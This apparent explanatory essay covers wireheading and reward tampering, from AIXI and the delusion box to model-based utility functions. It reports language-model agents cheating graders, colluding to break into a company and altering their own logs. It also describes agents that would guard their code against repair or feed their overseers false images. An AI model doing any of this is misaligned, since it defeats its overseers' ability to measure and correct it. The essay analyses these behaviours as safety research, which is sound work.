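# Goals over computational facts versus sensory reward as protection against wireheading

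## Agents, their inputs, and what tampering means

An artificial agent wireheads when it raises its measured success by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the intended task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera. This problem arises because designers can rarely measure what they care about directly. Instead, they write a program that turns sensor readings into a number, build an agent that makes the number large, and trust that the number will go up only when the task gets done. But an agent that can act on the world can often also tamper with the sensors, the program and the wires between them.

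One response is to make an agent's score depend on which computations the universe runs, and not directly on what the agent sees. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, sets out a theory of that name (IBP for short) that does this. They built the theory mainly to describe an agent that reasons about itself as part of the physical world. To ask whether it also removes the incentive to tamper, we first need to define some terms.

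### Actions, observations and scores

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical reward, an agent produces an action on each turn and its environment returns an observation. For example, the action might be a motor command and the observation a camera image. The record of actions and observations up to some moment is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 64 different histories three turns long, and a policy has to cover all of them, even though at most one occurs in any run.

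Reward is a number the agent receives on each turn, and a standard reinforcement learner looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Utility is more general because it assigns a number to a whole outcome, which might be a complete history or a state of the world. A loss measures how bad an outcome is, so the agent tries to minimize it. Kosoy and Appel work with losses, while most of the literature on wireheading uses rewards or utilities, but the difference is only a matter of convention. On a scale from 0 to 1, a utility of 0.6 is a loss of 0.4. "Objective" here means any of the three.

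What the objective is a function of matters much more. Textbook models usually make reward a function of the environment's state, but real systems have no direct access to that state. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) point out in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that in practice the reward always depends on some observation of the state, and that this observation can be corrupt. A sensory objective is a function of the agent's observations, or of its observations and actions.

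*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two rewards that the textbook model treats as one. The intended reward is the one that would encourage the intended task. The observed reward is the one the agent actually receives and maximises. Wireheading becomes possible once the agent's own actions can make the observed reward differ from the intended one.

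### The Cartesian picture

The turn-taking model assumes what *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes as a crisp division of the universe into agent and environment, which interact only through the actions the agent takes and the observations it receives. Kosoy and Appel call this framework Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from body, and an agent modelled this way is a Cartesian agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain, so the player can leave their brain out of their model of the game.

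The best-known Cartesian agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extended Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction to an agent that acts. AIXI does not know which environment it faces and assumes only that some computer program could generate it. It starts with every such program as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It drops programs that would have produced different observations from the ones it receives. On every turn it takes the action with the largest expected total of future reward, averaged over the programs that remain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average across all computable environments weighted in this way, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. No computer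 can run AIXI, and Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as more a formal definition than an algorithm.

AIXI receives its reward from the environment as an input, alongside its observation. AIXI's definition doesn't specify what the designer meant the reward to track. If an action would make the reward channel deliver the maximum reward forever, AIXI would rate that action very highly. Majha and colleagues note that a sufficiently intelligent approximation of AIXI, running on real hardware, would end up modifying its own reward signal.

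A strictly Cartesian agent is separate from its environment and cannot rewrite its own code, but this protection exists only in the model. A real robot's computer sits in the same room as its arm, so the robot may be able to tamper with it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "embedded". Embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and change themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them. A designer who reasons about such a machine in Cartesian terms will overlook actions that can alter the agent itself.

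Kosoy and Appel have a different complaint, which concerns the agent's beliefs. The laws of physics don't single out any observer or refer to cameras, so a Cartesian agent also needs "bridge rules" to predict its observations. These rules specify where in the universe the agent is and how, for example, a quantum wavefunction translates into pixel values. They make the true hypothesis longer, and an agent like AIXI penalises length. They also affect how seriously the agent takes false hypotheses. "Every pixel goes black" is a short description in terms of pixels but a very long one in terms of particles. For a Cartesian agent, the hypothesis that physics changes once every pixel goes black is therefore only slightly longer than the hypothesis that it doesn't, and the agent stays seriously unsure what would follow. Kosoy and Appel object that throwing a towel over the camera should not break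 physics. Observations thus have a privileged place in a Cartesian agent's beliefs, regardless of their place in its objective.

### Wireheading and its three targets

The idea of wireheading goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electric current delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the discovery began by chance. Olds had put a rat with an implanted electrode in an open field and was pressing a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current when he noticed that it kept returning to where the last burst had come. Tests followed in a Skinner chamber, a box in which an animal's own behaviour triggers the reward. Rats in such experiments pressed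 compulsively for the current and, as Everitt and colleagues summarise the result, even forgot to eat and sleep. The word "wireheading" came later from the science-fiction writer Larry Niven, who wrote in 1969 about people addicted to a current through their own brains.

Reward in a rat's brain normally goes with food, water and other things that keep rats alive, but the electrode produced reward without them. The analogy with machines is good in this respect, but looser in another, because the experimenters installed the wire, whereas the worry about artificial agents is that a capable one would find or build an equivalent for itself.

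Usage of "wireheading" has since changed. Some writers reserve it for an agent that alters its own reward program or reward signal, while Majha and colleagues also count the corruption of observations and beliefs. The broad sense is more useful for comparing objectives, provided we keep track of which of three things the agent interferes with.

An agent can tamper with the inputs to its objective, so that the scoring program stays as the designer wrote it but receives false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, by Ring and Orseau, describes the limiting case, a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations at will.

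An agent can also tamper with the objective, either by changing the program that computes the score or by changing the program's output. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that a capable game-playing agent could use it to set the score directly. An agent could do the same thing more easily by finding the memory address that holds its reward and writing a large number there. The rats are another example, since the current bypassed their senses.

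An agent whose objective is learned may tamper with the feedback used to train that objective. Designers often find it too hard to write a good reward function by hand, so they train one on human judgements instead. The agent may then gain by influencing those judgements or by avoiding them. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

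The boundary of input tampering is less obvious than these examples suggest, because it depends on the agent's task. Suppose an agent holds a photograph in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but, as Everitt and colleagues observe, the relation between the image and the features of the world that matter for the task has changed. Some changes in that relation are innocent, as when a robot turns its head. An agent tampers when it pushes the relation outside the range the designer intended.

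A score can also be misleading without any tampering. In a well-known case, an AI learning to play a boat-racing game found that it could collect a stray reward repeatedly by circling one spot, and it never finished the race. It did not interfere with the scoring mechanism, but the objective it was given was flawed. This is usually called specification gaming, and no protection against tampering prevents it.

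According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to tamper only if it is able to tamper and doing so raises the reward it observes. Isolating or encrypting the reward process is meant to stop the agent from being able to tamper, but they doubt that such defences will hold as agents become more capable. Changing the agent's objective leaves it able to tamper but is meant to remove the benefit of doing so. If IBP offers any protection, it is of this second kind.

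### A robot that makes diamonds

A small example lets us compare objectives on equal terms. A robot's task is to make diamonds in a workshop, and it has material for at most ten. Its success is the number of diamonds divided by ten, which ranges from 0 to 1. A camera points at the tray where finished diamonds go. In its single shift, the robot can do one of three things.

If the robot works, it will finish six diamonds. It can instead hold a picture of ten diamonds in front of its camera for the whole shift and make none. Or it can use its computer to run an exact simulation of a world that contains ten diamonds, again making none outside the computer. The robot knows all this in advance, and none of the actions requires it to give up anything but time.

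| Action | Diamonds in the workshop | Diamonds the camera shows | Diamonds in the simulated world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 6 | 6 | none simulated |
| Hold up the picture | 0 | 10 | none simulated |
| Run the simulation | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Two of these stipulations matter to the argument. Honest labour yields six diamonds rather than ten because an agent that could already earn the maximum by doing its job would gain nothing from cheating. The simulation is exact so that any objection to simulated diamonds must rest on something other than a lack of detail.

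The designer wants the robot to work, and would grade the three actions 0.6, 0 and 0. The robot's choice depends on what its score is computed from. If the score is computed from observations, the program counts diamonds in the camera image. Holding up the picture then earns 1.0 and working earns 0.6, so the robot holds up the picture.

The score could instead depend on the state of the workshop as represented in the robot's model of the world. If the model is accurate, it includes the fact that the robot is holding up a picture, so the robot will not conclude that there are diamonds on the tray. The robot then gains nothing from the picture and scores higher by working, as long as the model stays accurate and some part of the robot can correctly identify the diamonds in the model.

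A score that is a function of computations is harder to read off the table, because no column lists computations. Kosoy and Appel hold that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states or processes themselves. For an agent that maximises diamonds, they say the relevant computations are "simulations of the physics used to define 'diamonds'". A photograph of ten diamonds is not such a simulation, but the program in the third row of the table is, and the robot can run it without touching its camera, its scoring program or anyone's feedback.

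## Agents that maximise what they observe: the delusion box

A robot can crudely choose its own observations by holding a picture in front of its camera. In a 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau asked what very capable agents would do if they could choose their observations perfectly and without effort. They compared four agents with different objectives and argued that three of them would choose their own observations. Two of those three have no reward signal, so removing the reward signal does not solve the problem.

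### How the box works

All four agents are variants of AIXI and choose their actions in the same way. Each has a utility function over histories and a horizon function, which sets the weight of each future turn. The agents differ only in these two functions, so any difference in behaviour comes from what they pursue.

Their world has an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the actual world, where the diamonds would be, and the box sits between it and the agent. On each turn the inner environment produces a true observation, the box runs a program *d* on it, and the agent receives the output. Each of the agent's actions consists of a program to use as *d* and an ordinary action to which the inner environment responds. At the start *d* passes every observation on unchanged. If the agent sends a program that ignores its input and outputs an image of ten diamonds, the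 agent sees ten diamonds.

Ring and Orseau make the box easy to use. The inner environment has no access to the program, and the agent loses nothing by running it. The agent does not start out knowing that its actions have two components, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as each argument requires. The box represents the control a real agent would have over its immediate surroundings, including the hardware that issues its reward. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and some of the arguments are much more rigorous than others.

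### The reward-seeker

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Its utility on each turn is that reward, and it weights all turns equally up to a fixed horizon. According to Statement 1, this agent will use the box, since it can program the box to replace the reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

How confident must the agent be that the box exists? Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the reward it expects per turn without using the box. Programming the box earns 1 if the box exists, so it is worth at least P. Abstaining earns r if the box exists. For worlds with no box, Ring and Orseau generously credit abstaining with the maximum reward of 1, so abstaining is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

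P > Pr + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects nothing from honest work (r = 0) will use the box by the time P passes 0.5. For r = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.67, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. The diamond robot expects 0.6 from working, so its threshold is about 0.71, and it already knows that the picture will fool the camera.

These figures are upper limits, so a well-rewarded agent may be easier to tempt than they suggest. If honest work earns r whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, the condition is P > r. The agent can also try the box for one turn and go back to work if nothing happens. Suppose it has 100 turns left and r is 0.9. A failed trial loses 0.9, while a successful one raises the total from 90 to 100, so the trial is worth making once P passes about 0.08. Any agent that expects less than the maximum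 reward on some turn has something to gain from the box.

### A goal without a reward signal

Statement 2 is that an agent given a fixed goal instead of a reward will use the delusion box too. This goal-seeking agent's utility is 1 on the turn when it achieves its goal and 0 on every other turn, and it can achieve the goal only once. Its horizon function halves the value of success with each turn of delay. The environment does not send the agent a score, and at this stage the agent cannot edit the function that checks whether the goal has been met. But that function takes the sequence of observations as its input, so the box can satisfy it by producing the right sequence, regardless of what is happening in the inner environment.

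Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal lasts k turns, and achieving the goal without the box takes l turns. Using the box is worth at least P/2ᵏ, and working without it is worth at most 1/2ˡ. The agent therefore uses the box if P > 1/2ⁿ, where n = l − k is the number of turns the box saves, and may also use it when P is lower.

For example, suppose the diamond robot's goal is to see six diamonds on the tray. A single image satisfies this goal, but making six diamonds takes eight turns. The box saves seven turns, so the robot will use it once P passes 1/128, or about 0.8%. If the box saves twenty turns, a P of one in a million is enough. If it saves none, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the robot no reason to cheat. The threshold is therefore lowest for long, difficult tasks, which are also the tasks for which people most want capable agents.

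The threshold falls this fast only because the robot discounts future success so steeply. If success lost 1% of its value per turn instead of half, the robot would choose the box to save seven turns only if P were above 0.93. But the calculation also assumes that the robot is certain to succeed without the box, and any chance of failure would make the box more attractive.

The reward-seeker overwrites one number and can still see the world around it, but the goal-seeker blinds itself because it has to replace its observations with invented ones. Ring and Orseau compare both agents to human drug users and find the goal-seeker more similar.

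### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 on each turn that it correctly predicts its next observation. The argument for Statement 3, that this agent will use the box, depends on how many mistakes it must make to learn something. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the remaining hypotheses, so the agent needs about three mistakes to learn something it initially gave a probability of 1/8, and about a hundred for something that started at 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The class of all worlds with a delusion box has far more initial weight than the one world the agent inhabits, so the agent discovers that it has a box long before it understands its world. From then on it doesn't need to understand its world, because it can program the box to show a blank image forever and never make another mistake.

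The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite aim. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the environments that fit the history h, and it cares only about the value at one fixed distance in the future. To do well, it has to rule out as many environments as possible by then. According to Statement 4, an idealised version of this agent will not consistently use the box. This version chooses its actions with full knowledge of the true environment, but its utility still measures how much a learner could have ruled out. The agent itself determines the box's output, so that output fits every world that contains a box, and watching it for longer can't narrow the possibilities any further. The agent can rule out more by observing the inner environment, which the box would hide. Ring and Orseau expect a learning version to behave similarly.

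This utility is a function of the history, like the other three, so a sensory objective doesn't always lead to tampering, but it does when the agent can manufacture the observations that score well. An agent can manufacture rewards, fulfilled goals and correct predictions, but not information it doesn't already have.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. That is reasonable if the designer wants an agent that learns. But a knowledge-seeking robot in the workshop would make diamonds only while making them taught it something, and it might learn more by breaking the equipment. What it learned might also be useless. The environments in this model are deterministic programs, so the robot would keep ruling out hypotheses for as long as it watched random static on a screen. A designer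 could add a term to the utility function for diamonds observed, but the agent could satisfy that term by using the delusion box to show itself diamonds.

### When the agent can lose its code

Nothing in the model so far can harm the agent, so using the box carries no risk. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. The agent's action gains a third component, a proposal for its own next program. For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 on each turn that its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. Once this agent judges an action likely enough to make the environment delete its program, it never tries that action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

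Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-seeker with modifiable code behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent. The reward-seeker keeps the box set to a reward of 1 while its program is intact, and the reward falls to 0 if the environment replaces the program. The survival agent's utility is likewise 1 when its program is the original and 0 otherwise. The two agents also have the same horizon, so they choose the same actions.

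The equivalence relies on some convenient assumptions. The agent's program can be only one of two things, the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets the box to output 0. The rest of the agent's observation still carries information about the true reward, so the agent can fake its reward and still detect threats. The agent also already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from a learning agent, but they do not prove it. The equivalence no longer holds if we allow more replacement programs, because a reward-seeker would accept one that kept the reward at 1, whereas a survival agent would resist any replacement.

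Even so, the result should make a designer worry that an agent may guard its program, including against people who want to repair it, because it needs the program intact to keep its fake score. An agent that only watched a fake score would be useless but fairly harmless. The goal-seeker's case is less clear, because an agent that has blinded itself can't watch for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeker also has to survive to learn, but according to Statement 7 it does not become a mere survival agent, because staying intact does not by itself teach it anything.

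### Whether trained systems pursue reward

These agents maximise their utility functions by construction. Engineers instead train real systems with an algorithm that adjusts a neural network after each reward, and no step writes "get reward" into the network as its aim. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward will usually not become the aim of agents trained with policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that use reward to make certain actions more likely in certain situations. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

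Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at those moments, so the training strengthens the computations that deal with them. Later the robot works out what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more, and the rubbish would stay where it was. Turner argues that a robot which had come to care about clearing rubbish would see this as a reason to leave the button alone. He adds that the theorems guaranteeing reward-maximising behaviour don't apply to real agents, because real agents will never explore every option. Ring and Orseau simply assume that the agent explores enough to find the delusion box.

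One objection is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. If a robot gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects just as strongly for pursuing the goal as for pursuing the reward. This doesn't contradict Statement 1, because Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward but denies that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained by reinforcement learning.

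Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has replied to this argument. He accepts that agents do not pursue their reward signal by definition, but he worries that no feedback can penalise a system for valuing the signal. Suppose two diamond robots are trained on what the camera shows. One cares about diamonds and the other cares about the camera's count. While neither has a picture to hold up to the camera, both make diamonds and score 0.6. Once a picture is available, the robot that cares about the count scores 1.0 and training favours it. It never scores worse than the robot that cares about diamonds. The designers could watch for pictures and punish their use, but the punishment then becomes part of the signal, and a robot that values the signal has a reason to avoid getting caught.

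Demski's reply shows that feedback cannot rule out this kind of system, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Turner has suggested that timing could help. If a robot comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training, a desire for reward may never develop. Demski was tentatively doubtful, because a large network may contain the beginnings of both aims from the start. The timing argument is harder to apply to language models, which learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before their own reinforcement learning begins. In the 2022 essay, Turner set aside pretrained language models, which he had not yet analysed. He has since said that their prior knowledge of reward makes him less sceptical that training could produce a reward optimizer, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to do so.

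### Language models and their graders

Language models do interfere with their scoring. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, found models from several companies exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the set-up of its tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models understood that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. Asking them to stop had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's comparison of different instructions. The rate of cheating was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to "reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

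These results make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, but several others remain possible. A model that has learned to make tests pass by any available means would behave this way even if it had no concept of reward. Rogero describes the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more as mixed, with two studies mostly finding that they do and another finding the reverse.

Cheating can change a score greatly. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either number robust, and warned that prompts and task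 wording can also influence how often a model cheats. Some of the cheating consisted of uncovering hidden tests or answers, which is only loosely comparable to a delusion box because the model learns how it will be scored but does not change the scorer's observations.

In a more elaborate case in July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to fool it. At least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest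 in altering the records of their own actions. In the cases they saw, the stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer, not a person.

This is much closer to the delusion box, but it isn't clear that the agents resembled Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker. An error in the evaluation had given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete. Those agents weren't choosing a fake score over honest success, so the episode doesn't test the choice by which Turner defines a reward optimizer. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that maximised only its own reward would have little reason to do that, although Wijk and colleagues note that the agents recruiting volunteers often approached those with little budget left, who had less to lose. Wijk and colleagues attribute participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help other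 agents.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test motive more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. So Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

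Both copies then faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the large change came from telling it that the grader valued honesty.

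Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on coding style choices where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users and leadership, with no grader involved. This counts against the idea that later versions had merely become more responsive to documents about any authority. The trend was strong on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, and all the evidence comes from a single training run.

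They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to pass by modifying the tests. On one question of style, beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, from a different developer, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned modifying tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made the models more attentive to graders in general.

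This is evidence against any confident claim that training leaves a model indifferent to how it is scored. But the promise-breaking model was doing what it believed the grader would approve of, and it had no way to tamper with the grader in the experiment. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further modification. These two models would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything else they cared about. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model with some other aim would then have no reason to keep satisfying the grader. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker would still keep its reward at 1.

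## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

### Scoring the whole history

In 2011 Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner will rearrange its environment to get reward, whether or not this serves its designers' purpose. He proposed an "observation-utility" agent, which replaces the reward with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A reinforcement learner has a reason to manipulate whoever gives it reward, but Dewey's agent has a reason to do so only if that would lead to a history with high utility.

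Requiring an agent to have a utility function over histories rules out very little, because any agent can be described this way. For any rule of behaviour, we can assign a utility of 1 to histories in which every action follows the rule and 0 to all others. An agent that maximises this utility will follow the rule, even if the rule is to wirehead. Protection against wireheading therefore depends on which histories receive high utility. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker also has a utility function over histories, but its utility depends only on the observations, so faked success scores as highly as real success.

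However, a history also records what the agent did, so a utility function can score seeing ten diamonds after working differently from seeing ten diamonds after holding up a picture. Such a function is hard to write because no designer can list every action that would make a camera misleading. The designer needs a general way to estimate how many diamonds there are from everything the agent has done and seen.

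### Inferring a model and then scoring it

Hibbard (2011) proposes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the agent learn this for itself. In the first of two steps, the agent infers a model of its environment, which is a program that can contain hidden variables and chance events. For each candidate program q, the agent takes the probability that q would have produced the observations in its history h, given its actions, and multiplies this by a prior weight that is larger for shorter programs, as in AIXI. It then keeps only the program with the largest product, rather than averaging over programs.

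The second step computes utility from the model's variables. The agent usually can't be sure of their values, so it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's internal variables, and the sum runs over all such histories. For example, if the diamond robot's model gives a 70% chance of six diamonds on the tray and a 30% chance of four, its utility is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The camera image affects this number only as evidence about the tray.

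The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. This is easy for chess, where the designer can program the model in advance, and impossible if nobody knows anything about the environment. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests that the designer write a specification of what matters, using text, images or anything else that an algorithm could match to part of the learned model. The agent spends an initial period learning its model and then switches to the utility function built on it.

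### Two small worlds

Hibbard illustrates the idea with two worlds in which every variable is either true or false. The first has three environment variables, s, r and v, which change each turn:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true on the previous turn, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value instead.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

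The agent has two observations, which normally show s and v. It never observes r directly. One of its action variables, b, switches on a delusion box, which replaces both observations with values the agent has chosen. Another action variable, a, is a guess, and the utility is 1 on each turn that a equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise.

During training, the agent's observations usually run through a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in that cycle, so the agent needs a third to explain what it sees. When it turns the box on for a few turns and then off again, the cycle usually resumes as if the box had never been on. The environment must therefore store the sequence somewhere the box can't affect. Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent will very likely learn the true rules. He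 also ran a computer search over equally simple rules for the three variables, and only the true ones produced the observed cycle.

The specification now matches r, which always equals the value of s one turn earlier. With the box off, the agent has just seen that value, so its guess is always right. If it turns the box on for a turn, it has to predict s from older observations, and its next guess is right only 99% of the time. After seventy turns with the box on, its accuracy falls to about 72% and keeps drifting towards 50%. The false observations don't make up for this, because the utility doesn't depend on them and the agent knows it chose them itself. The agent therefore sets b to false and leaves the box off.

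In the second world, the agent can observe the variable its utility depends on, so cheating looks easier. The single observation normally shows s, but the agent can again replace it with a value of its choice. The variables r and v act as a counter, with r flipping every turn and v flipping whenever r was true on the previous turn. Every fourth turn, s takes a new random value and keeps it until the next change. The utility is 1 when the agent's guess on the previous turn equals "the environment variable that is observed".

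The agent acts before it observes on each turn, so it makes two of every four guesses without knowing the current value of s, and its best average score for guessing s is 0.75. The utility compares the guess with s itself, and the learned model includes the fact that the observation stops tracking s when the box is on. Leaving the box on would reduce the average to 0.5, so the agent keeps it off on the turn when s changes. Once the agent has seen the new value, it doesn't need to look again until the next change, so it has no preference about the box on the other turns. If the utility instead compared the guess with the observation, the agent could score 1 every turn by using the box to display its previous guess.

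These results are compatible with Ring and Orseau's, because Hibbard's utility depends on actions as well as observations. An agent that couldn't take its own actions into account would not know that it had blinded itself. Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents.

### What accurate sensors are worth

The diamond robot's model could have one variable for the diamonds on the tray and another for the diamonds in the camera image. If the robot's utility depends only on the first, the picture gives it no utility. Running the simulation also gives it none, provided that "diamond" matches objects on the tray and nothing inside the computer.

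Hibbard argues that such agents in general need accurate estimates of the variables they value, so they have to keep observing. This is true in his two worlds because both are guessing games, where better information directly improves the score. For the diamond robot, better information doesn't directly improve the score. If the robot expects a score of 0.54, looking at the tray will change its estimate to 0.6 or 0.4, but the average, weighted by probability, is still 0.54. Looking is useful to the robot only if it might change what the robot does next.

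The robot will often have a reason to protect its sensors. Suppose it has two furnaces and knows that one is broken, but not which. The working furnace would produce six diamonds and the broken one none. Choosing at random produces three diamonds on average (an expected score of 0.3), while looking first produces six (0.6). Because looking adds three diamonds, the robot has a reason to clean the camera's lens and keep pictures away from it, at least until it has looked. The best argument for Hibbard's approach is that the robot protects its sensors because doing so helps with its task, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every way of fooling a camera.

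By the same calculation, the robot would melt down its camera if that let it make four extra diamonds. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Neither does a robot that has made its last decision. Such agents have lost a reason to maintain their sensors, but they still have no reason to deceive themselves, because a fake image adds nothing to their utility.

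However, such agents may have a reason to deceive people. If the designer watches the same camera and might interrupt the work, the robot could gain by sending the designer false images while keeping the true ones for itself.

Hibbard also considers an agent that can rewrite its own utility function, and proves under certain assumptions that it will choose not to. The agent judges the rewrite by its current utility function. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this to his own reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and his family now, and predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing them.

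### Finding the diamonds in the model

This approach depends on matching "diamond" to the right variable. In Hibbard's two worlds, a short phrase matches exactly one variable. For the real world, he assumes suitable matching algorithms exist but doesn't discuss how they would work. An agent that finds no match will fail or keep learning in the hope of finding one. A false match could be worse, because the agent would competently pursue the wrong thing.

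Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, explains why false matches are likely. Suppose we want a robot to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button whenever they see one there. As with Demski's two diamond robots, several aims fit the training equally well: "apricot on the plate", "the person sees an apricot" and "the button is down". These aims lead to different behavior only once the robot can easily make fake apricots or reach the button.

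The diamond robot faces the same ambiguity. If the designer specifies "diamond" with a set of photographs, the variable that fits best may be the one for the camera image. The robot would then have a sensory objective again and hold up the picture. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a similar risk for systems that plan with powerful predictive models. They may choose actions whose predicted outcomes look good, when nobody can tell good outcomes from ones in which the measurements have been corrupted. The robot's model could represent the difference between an empty tray and a misleading image without the designer knowing where to find it. Inspecting the model may not help if, as Hibbard (2015) expects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, future systems learn models too complex for people to understand.

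A less ambitious approach is to train the agent not to tamper with its reward. In a comment on the Arbital page, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this is easier to try but expects less from it. If somebody else started interfering with the reward button, an agent that had learned only to avoid tampering might have no learned response. An agent that valued apricots would be more likely to keep pursuing them.

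Even if the utility function starts out tied to the right variable, that variable can disappear as the agent learns and its model changes. Suppose the robot's first model treats diamonds as a basic kind of object, and a later one contains only atoms and the bonds between them. The later model makes better predictions but has no "diamond" variable, so the robot has to work out which arrangements of carbon count as diamonds. Better predictions don't settle whether a film of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre thick counts, because that depends on what the designer wanted. Peter de Blanc called such episodes "ontological crises" and studied how to translate a utility function from one model to another.

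A sensory objective avoids this difficulty because it is defined over pixels, and that definition still applies if the robot's beliefs about physics change. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also tries to avoid it, by defining the loss over computations, which the agent can refer to under any model of physics.

### When the model is wrong

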